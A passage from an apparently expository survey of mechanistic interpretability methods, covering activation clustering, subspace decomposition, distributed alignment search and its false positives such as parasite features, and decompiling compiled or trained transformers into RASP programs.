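The result on the hard data isn't necessarily a failure of the clustering method. These transformers predict almost perfectly, but even an ideal observer who knew the whole process would name the current hidden state correctly only 56% of the time in the easy data and 38% in the hard data. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each of the four states. When the symbols reveal little, these probabilities change gradually, and there may not be four clusters to find. Abdullah X's experiment fixes the process behind the data but not the network's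 algorithm, so it can't fully distinguish a bad method from a network that has no variable for the hidden state.

A linear readout of the trained network's activations accounted for 93% of the variation in those ideal probabilities in the easy data and 78% in the hard data. But it worked about equally well on the untrained network. Without that comparison, the trained network's result could easily have been mistaken for evidence of learning.

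### Do the clusters affect the predictions?

Abdullah X also replaced a network's activation with one from another sequence and measured how much the prediction changed. In the easy data, the prediction changed by 0.236 when the replacement came from a different cluster and by 0.009 when it came from the same one. The gap between the two was 0.227 in the easy data, 0.072 in the medium data and 0.002 in the hard data.

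In a second test, Abdullah X moved the activation to the centre of a chosen cluster and compared the resulting prediction with the symbols that the corresponding state produces. On the medium data, the divergence fell from 0.385 to 0.188 with the correct cluster and was 0.394 with a wrong one. On the hard data, it was 0.0223 with the correct cluster and 0.0228 with a wrong one, so the choice of cluster made little difference.

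These interventions show that the clusters matter for prediction in the easy and medium cases. They are weaker evidence of an intermediate variable, because the activations appear to come from the output of the second layer, which is the last. If so, swapping in another sequence's activation just replaces the network's prediction with the one for that sequence. The test would then show only that activations in the same cluster lead to similar predictions, as one would expect of nearby points in the final layer's output. Swapping activations at an earlier layer would reveal more about how the network reaches its prediction.

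The main pattern held for a second table of transition probabilities, where the error rose from 0.158 to 0.324 to 0.466 as the data became harder. Applying a sparse autoencoder before clustering barely changed the error in the easiest case and increased it in the other two.

As with the factor method, this test supplies the number of groups. It sets k-means to find four clusters, then uses the true states to label them. The labeling matters less because it doesn't change which activations are in each cluster. But someone studying an unknown model would have neither the number of clusters nor the true states.

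### Splitting the activations into subspaces

K-means treats each activation as having one state, but most algorithms keep several variables at once. Five variables with three values each have 243 combinations, and looking for 243 clusters would make little sense. A better approach would find a separate part of the activation space for each variable.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) show that trained transformers sometimes have this structure. They ran five random processes in parallel and combined their outputs at each step into a single token. Three of the processes have three possible symbols each and two have four, which gives $3^3\times4^2=432$ possible tokens. A token's number doesn't reveal which symbols it stands for, so the network has to learn from the sequences that there are five processes.

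To predict well, the network must keep track of what its inputs so far imply about each of the five processes. Tracking the processes separately takes two numbers each, or 10 dimensions in total, while describing all their combinations jointly takes $3^5-1=242$. During training, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations fell to about 10. The joint description would have needed 135 to account for the same share. The main network was only 120 dimensions wide, too narrow for the joint description, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

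Counting dimensions this way requires no knowledge of the processes, but Shai and colleagues used the known processes to find which directions belonged to each one. Their result therefore shows that these groups of directions exist, but not that a method can find them without knowing the processes.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, try to find such subspaces without labels. They assume that a variable takes only one of its many possible values at a time, so the directions for those values can overlap with little harm. Different variables can be active together, so the network should keep their directions at right angles.

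The method rotates the activation space, divides it into subspaces, and adjusts the rotation to minimise the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour within each subspace. A three-dimensional example shows why this might work. Suppose one variable's values are stored as three directions in a horizontal plane and another variable is stored along the vertical axis. If the method separates the plane from the vertical axis, the points in the plane lie on three lines, so each has close neighbours. If it groups the vertical axis with one of the horizontal axes, the two variables mix and the points spread over a plane.

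The method also chooses the number of groups. It starts with many small subspaces and merges pairs that share too much information, measured by how well one predicts the other. The user still has to set the merging threshold, but this is a weaker requirement than knowing the number of variables.

In one test, Huang and Hahn used a toy network that stores 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. The method found two six-dimensional subspaces, and each depended almost entirely on one group. It also came close to the correct answer with other numbers of features and groups. This is the clearest success for blind grouping among these tests, although the toy data have exactly the structure the method assumes.

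For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used circuits that other researchers had already worked out. They replaced one subspace at a time and measured how much the effect of changing a known variable was concentrated in a single subspace. The score is 0 if all subspaces matter equally and approaches 1 if only one matters. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best of five alternatives and 0.21 for a random rotation, though the best alternative had a higher raw score on two of the five tests. A subspace that held two variables could still score well, because the score only measures how concentrated each variable is.

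*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* reports that parameter decomposition recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy transformer trained to continue repeated patterns. This is also encouraging, but training produced the circuit, so the "expected" circuit is the one researchers believe such models learn.

### What might go wrong on a compiled program

Tracr models could be hard for Huang and Hahn's method, even though their variables are already in separate subspaces, because the variables in a program usually depend on each other. In `frac_prevs`, the token completely determines `is_x`. The two therefore share a lot of information, and the merging rule would probably put them in one group, which would hide the program's first step. The five processes and the toy features avoid this problem because their variables aren't computed from one another.

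Grouping by connections could separate `is_x` from the token, since the attention head reads `is_x` and not the token. However, the method would need data from interventions. On ordinary inputs, the token predicts the head's output just as well as `is_x` does, so it's impossible to tell from recorded activations alone which of them the head uses. Saulus and colleagues included interventions in their simulated data, and it would be easy to do the same with a compiled model by changing `is_x` without changing the token.

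## Can a test confirm variables the network does not use?

Swapping `is_x` in a compiled model is easy because Tracr's labels give its exact location. In a trained network, a variable may lie along an unknown direction that involves hundreds of neurons, so researchers use gradient descent to search for a direction along which swapping values has the effect the algorithm predicts. If the search is flexible enough, it can find such a direction whether or not the network uses the variable.

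### Learning what to swap

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the standard search, called distributed alignment search (DAS). They explain it with a small network that computes AND. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

$$h_1=x_1\cos 20^\circ-x_2\sin 20^\circ,\qquad h_2=x_1\sin 20^\circ+x_2\cos 20^\circ.$$

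The network returns "true" if $h_1+h_2-1.8$ is above zero, which happens only on (1, 1).

Suppose we guess that $h_1$ holds the first input. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replace the base's $h_1$ with the source's. The algorithm now has two 1s and returns "true". The network has 0.60 from the source and 0.94 from the base, which gives −0.26, so it returns "false".

The guess fails only because it uses the wrong coordinates. The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the hidden units back gives two coordinates that equal $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly. If we swap the first coordinate and then rotate by 20 degrees again to return to the hidden units, the network gets about 0.08 and returns "true".

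DAS learns such a rotation from examples:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Multiply both sets of activations by a rotation matrix.
3. Replace the first few coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
4. Let the network finish its computation, compare its output with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation to bring the two closer.

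The network's weights never change. If the variable takes up a single coordinate, the swap has a simple form. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations on the base and the source, and $v$ the learned direction, with length 1. The new activation is

$$h'=h_b+\big(v\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,v.$$

The swap reads the difference between the two runs along $v$ and writes it back along $v$.

In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a network to classify whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. With 16 neurons in a layer and 8 coordinates for each variable, DAS found the two expected variables, "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal", with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% in the first layer. Searching over groups of whole neurons reached at most 60%. A rival algorithm that stores the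 first object got about 50%, which is chance, so DAS doesn't confirm every hypothesis. But these scores were measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation.

### A perfect score for the wrong variable

A second experiment shows that a 100% IIA can mislead even with a rotation. The language model BERT had to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. The proposed variable was whether the first word implies the second. DAS found this variable with an IIA of 100%.

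Geiger and colleagues then learned a second rotation to see whether they could split the variable's coordinates into smaller parts. One part carried the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The coordinates therefore held codes for the two words, and the network had not yet computed the relation between them. Swapping both codes has the same effect as swapping the relation, because later layers compute the relation from the codes. In the equality network, the same check reached an IIA of only about 51%, so that network seems to have computed whether the pair was equal.

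They also ran DAS on untrained networks, which perform at chance on the equality task. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random network contains many directions to choose from.

### With no limits on the map, every algorithm fits

A rotation is only one kind of alignment map. The theory of causal abstraction allows any invertible change of coordinates, including nonlinear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test empty. Under five assumptions, any network passes the test for any algorithm that solves the same task:

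- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

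The network that adds three digits, $x+y+z$, illustrates the proof. After the swap described earlier, the hypothesis that the network first computes $x+y$ predicts an output of 12, and the rival hypothesis that it stores $x$ alone predicts 9.

The map gives every activation new coordinates, each of which is enough to identify the whole input. Swapping the first coordinate then produces a mixture in which that coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so we can choose which unused activation the map converts it back into. We choose one from which the network returns 12 to confirm the first hypothesis, or one from which it returns 9 to confirm the rival. Either test passes because the map already encodes the answer that hypothesis predicts, and the network only outputs it.

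The second and third assumptions are the most doubtful. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random, real-valued weights. They also tested 1.28 million inputs on the small network they trained and found no two with the same activations. The third can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, though earlier work suggests it rarely fails in practice.

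### Can training find such a map?

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but the map might be impossible to learn. To find out, Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment with an invertible neural network as the map. With a linear map, the IIA had dropped in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network uses its variables. With the nonlinear map, the IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. On an untrained network, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%.

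No map confirmed one false hypothesis, the algorithm that stores the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50%. When the researchers used only 1,000 training swaps, the nonlinear map fitted them with an IIA above 99%, but with 1.28 million it couldn't get above 55% even on the training data. The map was probably too small to hold the table that the proof requires. The result also makes this rival algorithm a weaker control in the original DAS experiment. It may have failed there because the first object, a list of four numbers, is harder to transfer than an equality variable, which is a single yes or no.

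The second task was indirect object identification. The proposed variable records which of the two names in the prompt is repeated. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task, but with a nonlinear map, all four passed the test perfectly before they were trained.

For the largest model, Sutter and colleagues also measured IIA throughout training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every step they checked. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. Their intuition is that the linear map, rather than the eight-layer one, tracks what the model has learned, but they say they can't justify this formally.

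### Gender and verb number

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can also confirm false variables. They imagine adding one neuron to an ordinary English model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The neuron is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if feminine. It has no outgoing weights, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original.

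The false hypothesis is that gender controls verb number, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". Let $g$ be the idle neuron's activation and $n$ the model's activation along the direction that controls number. The model produces a plural verb whenever $n$ is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so let $n=-0.5$ for both. The base input, "the man", then has $(g,n)=(-1,-0.5)$, and the source input, "the woman", has $(g,n)=(1,-0.5)$.

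Swapping $g$ alone leaves $n$ at −0.5, so the verb stays singular. But suppose DAS picks the direction halfway between the two, $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The source and base differ by (2, 0), so the swap adds (1, 1) to the base. This gives (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural, as the false hypothesis predicts. The swap has copied gender from a neuron that does nothing into the direction that controls number.

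A rotation has limited power to do this. If $n$ had been −1.5, the same swap would have raised it only to −0.5. A general linear map has no such limit because it can read along one direction and write along another. For example, it can use $g$ and $n-2g$ as its new coordinates, and $n-2g$ is 0.5 on the base. If we change $g$ to 1 and hold $n-2g$ at 0.5, $n$ has to become 2.5, so a swap that appears to change only gender also changes the number.

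The 2 can be any multiplier $\lambda$ that makes swaps between genders change the verb and swaps within a gender leave it alone. When the two directions are at right angles, the condition is

$$\frac{m+s}{2d}<\lambda<\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}}.$$

$d$ is how far each gender lies from zero along the direction that separates them, $m$ is the largest size of $n$ on any input, and $s$ is the size of $n$ beyond which the verb's number is certain. The gap is the smallest distance between $s$ and the size of $n$, and the spread is the variation in $g$ within one gender. A suitable $\lambda$ exists whenever the values within each gender are close enough together. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting false variable a parasite feature. They prove a similar theorem for rotations, which require the two genders to be much further apart.

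### Parasite features in real models

Language models have no artificial idle neuron, but they have directions that separate masculine from feminine subjects, so Sutter and colleagues tested the gender hypothesis on Pythia-1B. Their map rotates the activations and then applies a linear map to two of the coordinates, which makes it only slightly more flexible than a rotation. With this map, they could make gender control the verb in many layers.

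They repeated the test on two other models and measured how much a swap changed the odds of a plural verb against a singular one. In Qwen2-1.5B, a swap at the best layer changed the odds about 17-fold with the new map and 8-fold with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the figures were 12-fold and 13-fold, so the plain rotation confirmed a false variable just as well as the new map.

The researchers checked what the map had captured in Pythia-1B by moving activations to points across the two-dimensional plane and recording how the verb changed. Masculine and feminine prompts formed separate clusters, but both lay in the region where the verb did not change. For a true variable, whether the subject is singular or plural, each cluster lay in the region that produced its own verb form. This check is useful because it shows where the model's activations lie before any swap.

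The second task is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible. People add 27 and 64 by adding 7 and 4, writing 1 and carrying 1. The *MIB* benchmark proposes that Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for this carry. If it does, swapping in the zero carry from 18 + 11 should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one at layer 20.

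Sutter and colleagues then used the same map to test the absurd claim that the carry changes the sum by 3, or by any other number from 1 to 9. The test succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. The model can't be using the carry in all these ways, so the success with 10 is very weak evidence that the model carries a ten at this point.

They also erased the two dimensions they had found with the map. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while erasing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Random digits produce a carry 45% of the time, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the model relied on these dimensions for carrying. Sutter and colleagues note that other parts of the model could have compensated, and that the model may still have a carry variable stored in a nonlinear form that their map can't capture.

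### The earlier dispute over illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described a problem similar to the idle gender neuron in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They showed that a swap can make a model behave as if a variable had changed by activating a "dormant parallel pathway". This requires one direction that varies with the variable but doesn't affect the output, and another that could affect the output but is inactive on ordinary inputs. A swap along a direction between them uses the variation in the first to activate the second. Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion. They don't reject such swaps, but argue that researchers need further evidence that the direction is the right one.

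According to *Parasite Features*, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine variable can also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. Suppose a network stores a variable $u$ as the pair $(u,u)$, and later layers read only the first number. The natural direction to swap is (1, 1), whose second component has no effect. The swap is still faithful, because the first number varies with $u$ on ordinary inputs and later layers use it. So a swap isn't necessarily an illusion just because part of its direction has no effect.

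The reply is right about this example, but it doesn't justify the gender variable, because the position along the number direction doesn't vary with gender until someone intervenes. Parasite features also cover more cases than the original illusion. The direction that separates the inputs may be a real feature that the model uses for something else, and the direction that changes the output may be active on ordinary inputs. Pythia-1B, for example, may well use its gender direction to choose between "he" and "she".

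Part of the dispute is over whether a causal test should establish that a swap can control the output or how the model chooses its verbs. The gender variable meets only the first standard, because the model does not use it to choose verbs.

### When several answers pass

Méloux and colleagues found that many circuits and two different algorithms all passed the same tests on their small XOR networks. This problem is separate from parasite features, because the only answer that passes a test could be a parasite feature, and several passing answers could all describe the same computation correctly. Parasite features can still add to the number of passing answers, since any suitable pair of directions provides another variable that passes.

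Bayat Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits in Pythia models, which is evidence of the second situation. They extracted the circuits from separate groups of prompts, with tokens ranging from common to rare. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Their tests might have been unable to detect different mechanisms, so they built a case with a known difference. They trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. The same procedure then found circuits that differed in their edges and their function. This makes it more plausible that the Pythia circuits are interchangeable. Two algorithms with different intermediate variables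 are a harder problem, because they are conflicting explanations of how the network reaches its answer.

### Which checks help

Restricting the map to rotations removes the worst failures, such as the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models. But this restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and some evidence suggests that models store certain concepts, such as the days of the week, on a circle. A rotation could therefore miss a variable that the network uses. The GPT-2 Medium result shows that a rotation can also still confirm a variable the network does not use.

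Testing on new inputs detects maps that have memorised their answers. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but worked perfectly on the trained one. Every study that uses a flexible map should run this check with inputs that contain new words, not just new combinations of old ones.

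However, it doesn't catch parasite features. In another experiment from *Parasite Features*, Llama 3.1 8B classified reviews as positive or negative. The map made the topic of the review, food or entertainment, control the answer. On nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training data, a swap changed the odds 37-fold on average. The map had learned a link between two real directions, and that link works for any word the model places along them.

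An untrained network is a useful control here for the same reason it was in the test that clustered activations into states. But a parasite feature may pass this control, because an untrained model probably has no direction that reliably controls verb number. A map could fail on the untrained model and succeed on the trained one only because training created the direction the map relies on.

Controls with false algorithms address this more directly. The best example is the carry experiment, because changing the sum by 3 needs the same inputs, map and amount of training as changing it by 10. A false algorithm that is much harder to fit, like the one that stores the first object, is weaker evidence when it fails. Researchers should also test swaps that the hypothesis predicts will have no effect. In the review experiment, one such swap, between two reviews on the same topic, changed the odds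 about fourfold.

Another check is whether the swapped activations resemble any that the network produces by itself. This would catch many illusions, but it could miss cases where a parasite feature moves an activation to a value that the network normally produces on other inputs.

### What a known algorithm adds

All these checks give indirect evidence about a trained model, because nobody has a list of its true variables. In a compiled model, an evaluator can propose a variable that is certainly absent and see whether the test confirms it.

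The `frac_prevs` model tracks the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". After the first MLP layer, its residual stream already has a dimension $t$ that is 1 when the token is "c" and that no later component uses. The false hypothesis is that changing an "a" to a "c" raises the count of "x". A linear map can use $t$ and $\texttt{is\_x}-t$ as its coordinates. With the base "xacx" and the source "acxa", swapping $t$ at the second position changes it from 0 to 1. Holding $\texttt{is\_x}-t$ at 0 then forces `is_x` to become 1 as well. The network's output changes from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4, as if the second token had been an "x".

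In a trained model, this could be mistaken for a discovery about the letter "c". Here the evaluator knows from the labels that the program never uses "c", and can confirm it by copying $t$ alone, which leaves the output unchanged. The labels also show where the map is wrong, because the swap reads from $t$ and writes to `is_x`.

An evaluator could repeat this with many true and false variables and count how many of each a method confirms. None of the experiments above did so. The counts would help in choosing a map, since *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* finds no principled rule for that choice. The evaluator could start with rotations, make the map gradually more flexible, and stop when it begins to confirm false variables faster than true ones.

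The error rates would not transfer directly to trained models. Tracr's variables take exact values, so the spread within each class is zero and any sufficiently large $\lambda$ satisfies the condition for a parasite feature. A compiled model may therefore produce more false positives than a noisy trained one. InterpBench models have learned weights, but their labels identify only whole heads and MLP layers. An evaluator couldn't use them to tell whether a direction inside the right component was the true variable or a parasite.

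## Can the whole program be read back from the weights?

Even with a correct grouping, a person still has to work out what each group computes. A more demanding kind of simplification turns the weights into a program that lists the variables and gives the rule for computing each one. Researchers call this decompiling, because it reverses the work of a compiler such as Tracr. A program also covers inputs of different lengths, whereas a circuit usually describes how the model handles one kind of prompt.

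### Learning to undo the compiler

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a transformer to translate weights into RASP code. They generated random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, discarded any that failed Tracr's checks, and compiled the rest, which gave them about 533,000 pairs of programs and weights. The decompiler reads each weight matrix as one token, labelled with its layer and role, and writes the program piece by piece.

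They tested it on 1,000 more programs in two ways. In one test, the decompiler predicted each piece after seeing the correct program up to that point. In the other, it saw only what it had already written:

| Decompiled programs that are | Shown the correct program so far | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| Able to run | 60% | 91% |
| Equivalent to the original | 41% | 73% |

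The paper's headline figures, over 30% identical and over 70% equivalent, come from different columns. Only the right-hand column applies to an unknown model, because nobody has the correct program to show the decompiler. Even the 26% may include some memorised programs, because about 5% of a sample of 10,000 generated programs were duplicates, and Thurnherr and Riesen don't report removing test programs that also occurred in the training data.

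Two programs are "equivalent" if they give the same outputs. In one example, the original and decompiled programs applied different functions to a count. One took the absolute value and the other replaced negative numbers with 0. Both give the same result because a count is never negative.

That mismatch is harmless, but equivalent programs can also have completely different variables. The permutation checkers by Sun and Toneva, for example, either sort the list or count duplicates. On the list 3 1 2, a sorting program computes 1 2 3, while a counting program finds that each number occurs once. Both return "true". If a decompiler returned the counting program for a model compiled from the sorting program, the counting program would pass the equivalence test even though every intermediate variable was wrong. So the share of decompiled programs with entirely correct variables is between 26%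 and 73%.

Compiled weights also make the task much easier than it would be for a trained model. Tracr builds the same operation in the same way each time, so the decompiler can learn to recognise the resulting patterns. Gradient descent has no such conventions. Suppose one component writes to the residual stream with a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and a later one reads from it with $W_{\text{in}}$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

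$$W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}=(W_{\text{in}}M^{-1})(MW_{\text{out}}).$$

Without layer normalisation, we could make this change throughout the network and alter nearly every weight without affecting any output. Tracr always produces the same one of these equivalent networks, but training could produce any of them.

Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge this gap and suggest training the decompiler on compressed Tracr models, whose weights are partly learned. Size is another obstacle, since their decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it decompiles.

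### Rewriting a trained transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, use a different approach that works on some ordinary trained transformers. They rewrite the model's computations as a very long program, then delete most of it. The program is written in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a RASP dialect that uses softmax attention and allows learned matrices inside its operations.

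The rewriting starts from the input. At position $i$, the residual stream begins as $Et_i+Pp_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are one-hot vectors for the token and its position, and $E$ and $P$ are the model's embedding matrices. If a head in the first layer has query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$, its attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$(Et_i+Pp_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(Et_j+Pp_j).$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each becomes a `select` line in the program. One of them is $t_i^\top(E^\top Q^\top KE)\,t_j$. The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so we can read from it which tokens attend to which. It doesn't depend on $M$, because $M$ and its inverse cancel.

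The head's output can be split in the same way, into an average of tokens and an average of positions. Later layers can use these averages as new variables.

The number of variables grows quickly. In a model with four heads per layer, every head makes an averaged copy of each existing variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five. The method also tries to split each MLP layer into a separate function of each variable, which doubles the number. Two initial variables therefore become 20 after one layer and 20,000 after four. Since the `select` lines cover every pair of variables, the program for a four-layer model has 16,201,616 lines.

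Layer normalisation can't be split up like this, because it divides the vector by a number that depends on all the entries. The method replaces that number with a learned constant, which works only if the model behaves almost the same afterwards.

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues give each connection a trainable gate, much as subnetwork probing does. When a gate closes, a learned constant replaces the missing value. The method first prunes connections between whole components, then the separate paths through those that remain, and finally individual `select` terms, so it never writes out all 16 million lines. It also tries to replace the remaining matrices and MLP functions with simple operations from a library, such as "attend where the key equals the query".

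For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the programs decompiled from a one-layer model and a four-layer model shrank from 56 and 16,201,616 lines, respectively, to the same three lines. These lines average the tokens seen so far and return the one with the largest share.

### Which models yielded programs

Huang and colleagues trained small models on 11 algorithmic tasks, including sorting, copying, counting and addition. They trained others on 17 formal languages, where the model has to predict which symbols may come next. They trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. For each task they kept the model that did best on long inputs, so the results describe favourable cases.

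Decompiling counted as successful if the program and the model gave the same answer on at least 90% of inputs, with every scored position correct:

| | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
|---|---|---|
| Model worked on longer inputs | 8 | 14 |
| Of these, decompiled | 8 | 9 |
| Model failed on longer inputs | 3 | 3 |
| Of these, decompiled | 0 | 0 |

The programs matched their models on 95% of inputs on average. When the researchers retrained the eight successful algorithmic models with ten random seeds each, they could decompile 56 of the 80 new models, including all ten sorting models but only one of the ten counting models.

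The extracted programs were often more alike than the networks. The ten models trained on the most-frequent-character task had seven different pruned graphs, but all gave the same program because D-RASP leaves out which head or layer does each step. Leaving this out is useful for coarse-graining because it removes differences that don't matter to the algorithm.

The sorting program shows that a model doesn't necessarily learn the known algorithm for a task. The handwritten program, `sort_unique`, computes each token's target position, `target_pos`, but the extracted program has no such variable. It writes the sorted list one number at a time, and at each step attends mostly to the smallest number above the one it has just written. For the list 10 15 4 9, it goes from 4 to 9, then to 10 and 15. An evaluator who searched this model for `target_pos` would be looking for the wrong variable. The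 difference may be partly due to the set-up, since these models generate their answers in order while `sort_unique` fills in all positions at once.

For correctly nested brackets with at most four open at a time, the program needs counts to enforce the limit, but attention gives it only the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and BOS. BOS occurs exactly once, so its share is one divided by the length of the input. The program therefore allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of BOS.

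The method couldn't decompile five of the formal languages that the models handled, and layer normalisation caused all five failures. One of the five was the bracket language with a maximum depth of three, even though the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve.

The link between success on long inputs and readable programs also comes partly from how Huang and colleagues measured success. A program had to match its model's answers, including any erratic wrong ones, on inputs of up to 150 tokens. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, three of six models that had failed on long inputs passed the normalisation step. The other three still didn't, so erratic answers on long inputs can't explain every failure.

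Some of the programs still take work to read. The library supplied 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the final projections and 19% of the MLP functions. For the rest, a person has to study heatmaps of learned matrices or example inputs and outputs.

### Are the extracted variables the right ones?

Huang and colleagues tested the method on models trained in the ordinary way, and report no test on a model with a known program. The 95% match therefore shows that the programs behave like the models, but not that they have the same intermediate variables. It is stronger evidence of shared variables than a match from an unrelated program, because each program comes from the model's own weights. But the method also refits MLP functions, learns constants and adjusts matrices to reproduce the output, so the final program could compute some answers in a different way from the model.

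The method would probably also leave out a variable from the compiled model for `frac_prevs`. The model's first MLP layer computes `is_x`, and a head then averages it. The method replaces an MLP with a linear map wherever it can, and `is_x` is a linear function of the one-hot token. The extracted program would therefore probably average the tokens directly and read off the share of "x". That program would be correct and shorter, but it would not contain `is_x`. Anyone scoring the method would have to decide in advance whether the omission counts as a mistake.

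InterpBench models would be a harder test, since they have learned weights and known steps. Interchange interventions could also show whether changing a variable in the extracted program has the same effect as changing the corresponding values in the network.

### Testing a prescribed program

If theory already supplies a program, researchers can check whether a trained model uses it. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, did this for adding 1 to an $n$-bit binary number, with the result wrapping round to zero after the largest number. The program is in B-RASP, a version of RASP in which every value is true or false. At each position $k$, it has three variables:

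- the input bit $b_k$
- the carry, which is 1 if all the bits to the right of position $k$ are 1
- the output bit, which is 1 if exactly one of the other two is 1 (exclusive-or).

For example, 1011 (eleven) becomes 1100 (twelve):

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on numbers of 8 to 24 bits, and all of them got every test number right. They then used DAS to look for each variable along a single direction after each attention and MLP layer. For 16-bit numbers, the input bit had an IIA of 0.98 after the first attention layer, the carry had 0.96 after the first MLP layer, and the output bit had 0.97 after the second. These locations match the program. Across all sizes, the best scores ranged from 0.95 to 0.99.

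An untrained network scored 0.50, which is chance. Ordinary linear probes could read the variables with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping values along the probes' directions gave an IIA of only 0.68 to 0.82. So a direction that works for reading a variable does not always work well for changing it.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the trained transformer implements the prescribed circuit. The result for the carry is good evidence for part of this claim. Finding the output bit in the last layer is much weaker evidence, because that bit is the network's answer and any accurate network should have it there.

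The evidence on how the network computes the carry is also weaker. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, so attention must already have brought it information about all the bits to the right. After the first attention layer, the single-direction test for the carry scored only 0.53. That information is presumably spread over several directions, and the three-variable program doesn't describe it.

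A different algorithm could also pass. To add 1, a network could find the last 0 and flip it and every bit after it. In 1011, the last 0 is at position 2, so flipping positions 2 to 4 gives 1100. The carry is 1 at exactly those positions, so a network that used this method might contain the same carry variable without computing it the way the program does.

Lu and colleagues tested two wrong programs, which replace the final exclusive-or with AND or OR. The output bit's IIA fell to 0.52 and 0.54. But these programs give wrong answers, so the test can't rule out another algorithm that gives right ones. The OR result is also puzzling, because OR differs from exclusive-or only when the input bit and the carry are both 1. In random 16-bit numbers, this happens at one of the 16 positions on average. A direction that holds the network's real output should therefore agree with the OR program most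 of the time, but the score was near chance.

The team also repeated the test throughout training. With 16 bits, the network had memorised its training numbers by about step 1,800 but didn't get new ones right until about step 18,600. The three variables appeared shortly before that, first the input bit, then the carry, then the output. Some rise in scores was expected as the network improved, because a network that gives wrong answers can't score well on this test. The order is more informative because the program computes the variables in the same order.

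### Training models that convert to code

Researchers can also restrict training so that the resulting transformer always converts to code, instead of decompiling an ordinary one. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced models of this kind. As in Tracr, every variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream. Each basic attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A rule matches each possible query to a single key, and the head copies the value from the nearest position with that key. Other heads count matches, and MLP layers act as lookup tables.

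Gradient descent can't directly choose between discrete options, such as which variable a head reads, so during training the model uses a weighted mixture of them. A falling "temperature" setting gradually concentrates the weight on one option. After training, the most likely option for each choice is kept, and the resulting discrete model is converted into a Python program that gives the same outputs. Friedman and colleagues trained such models on sorting, bracket matching and some language tasks, including finding names in text.

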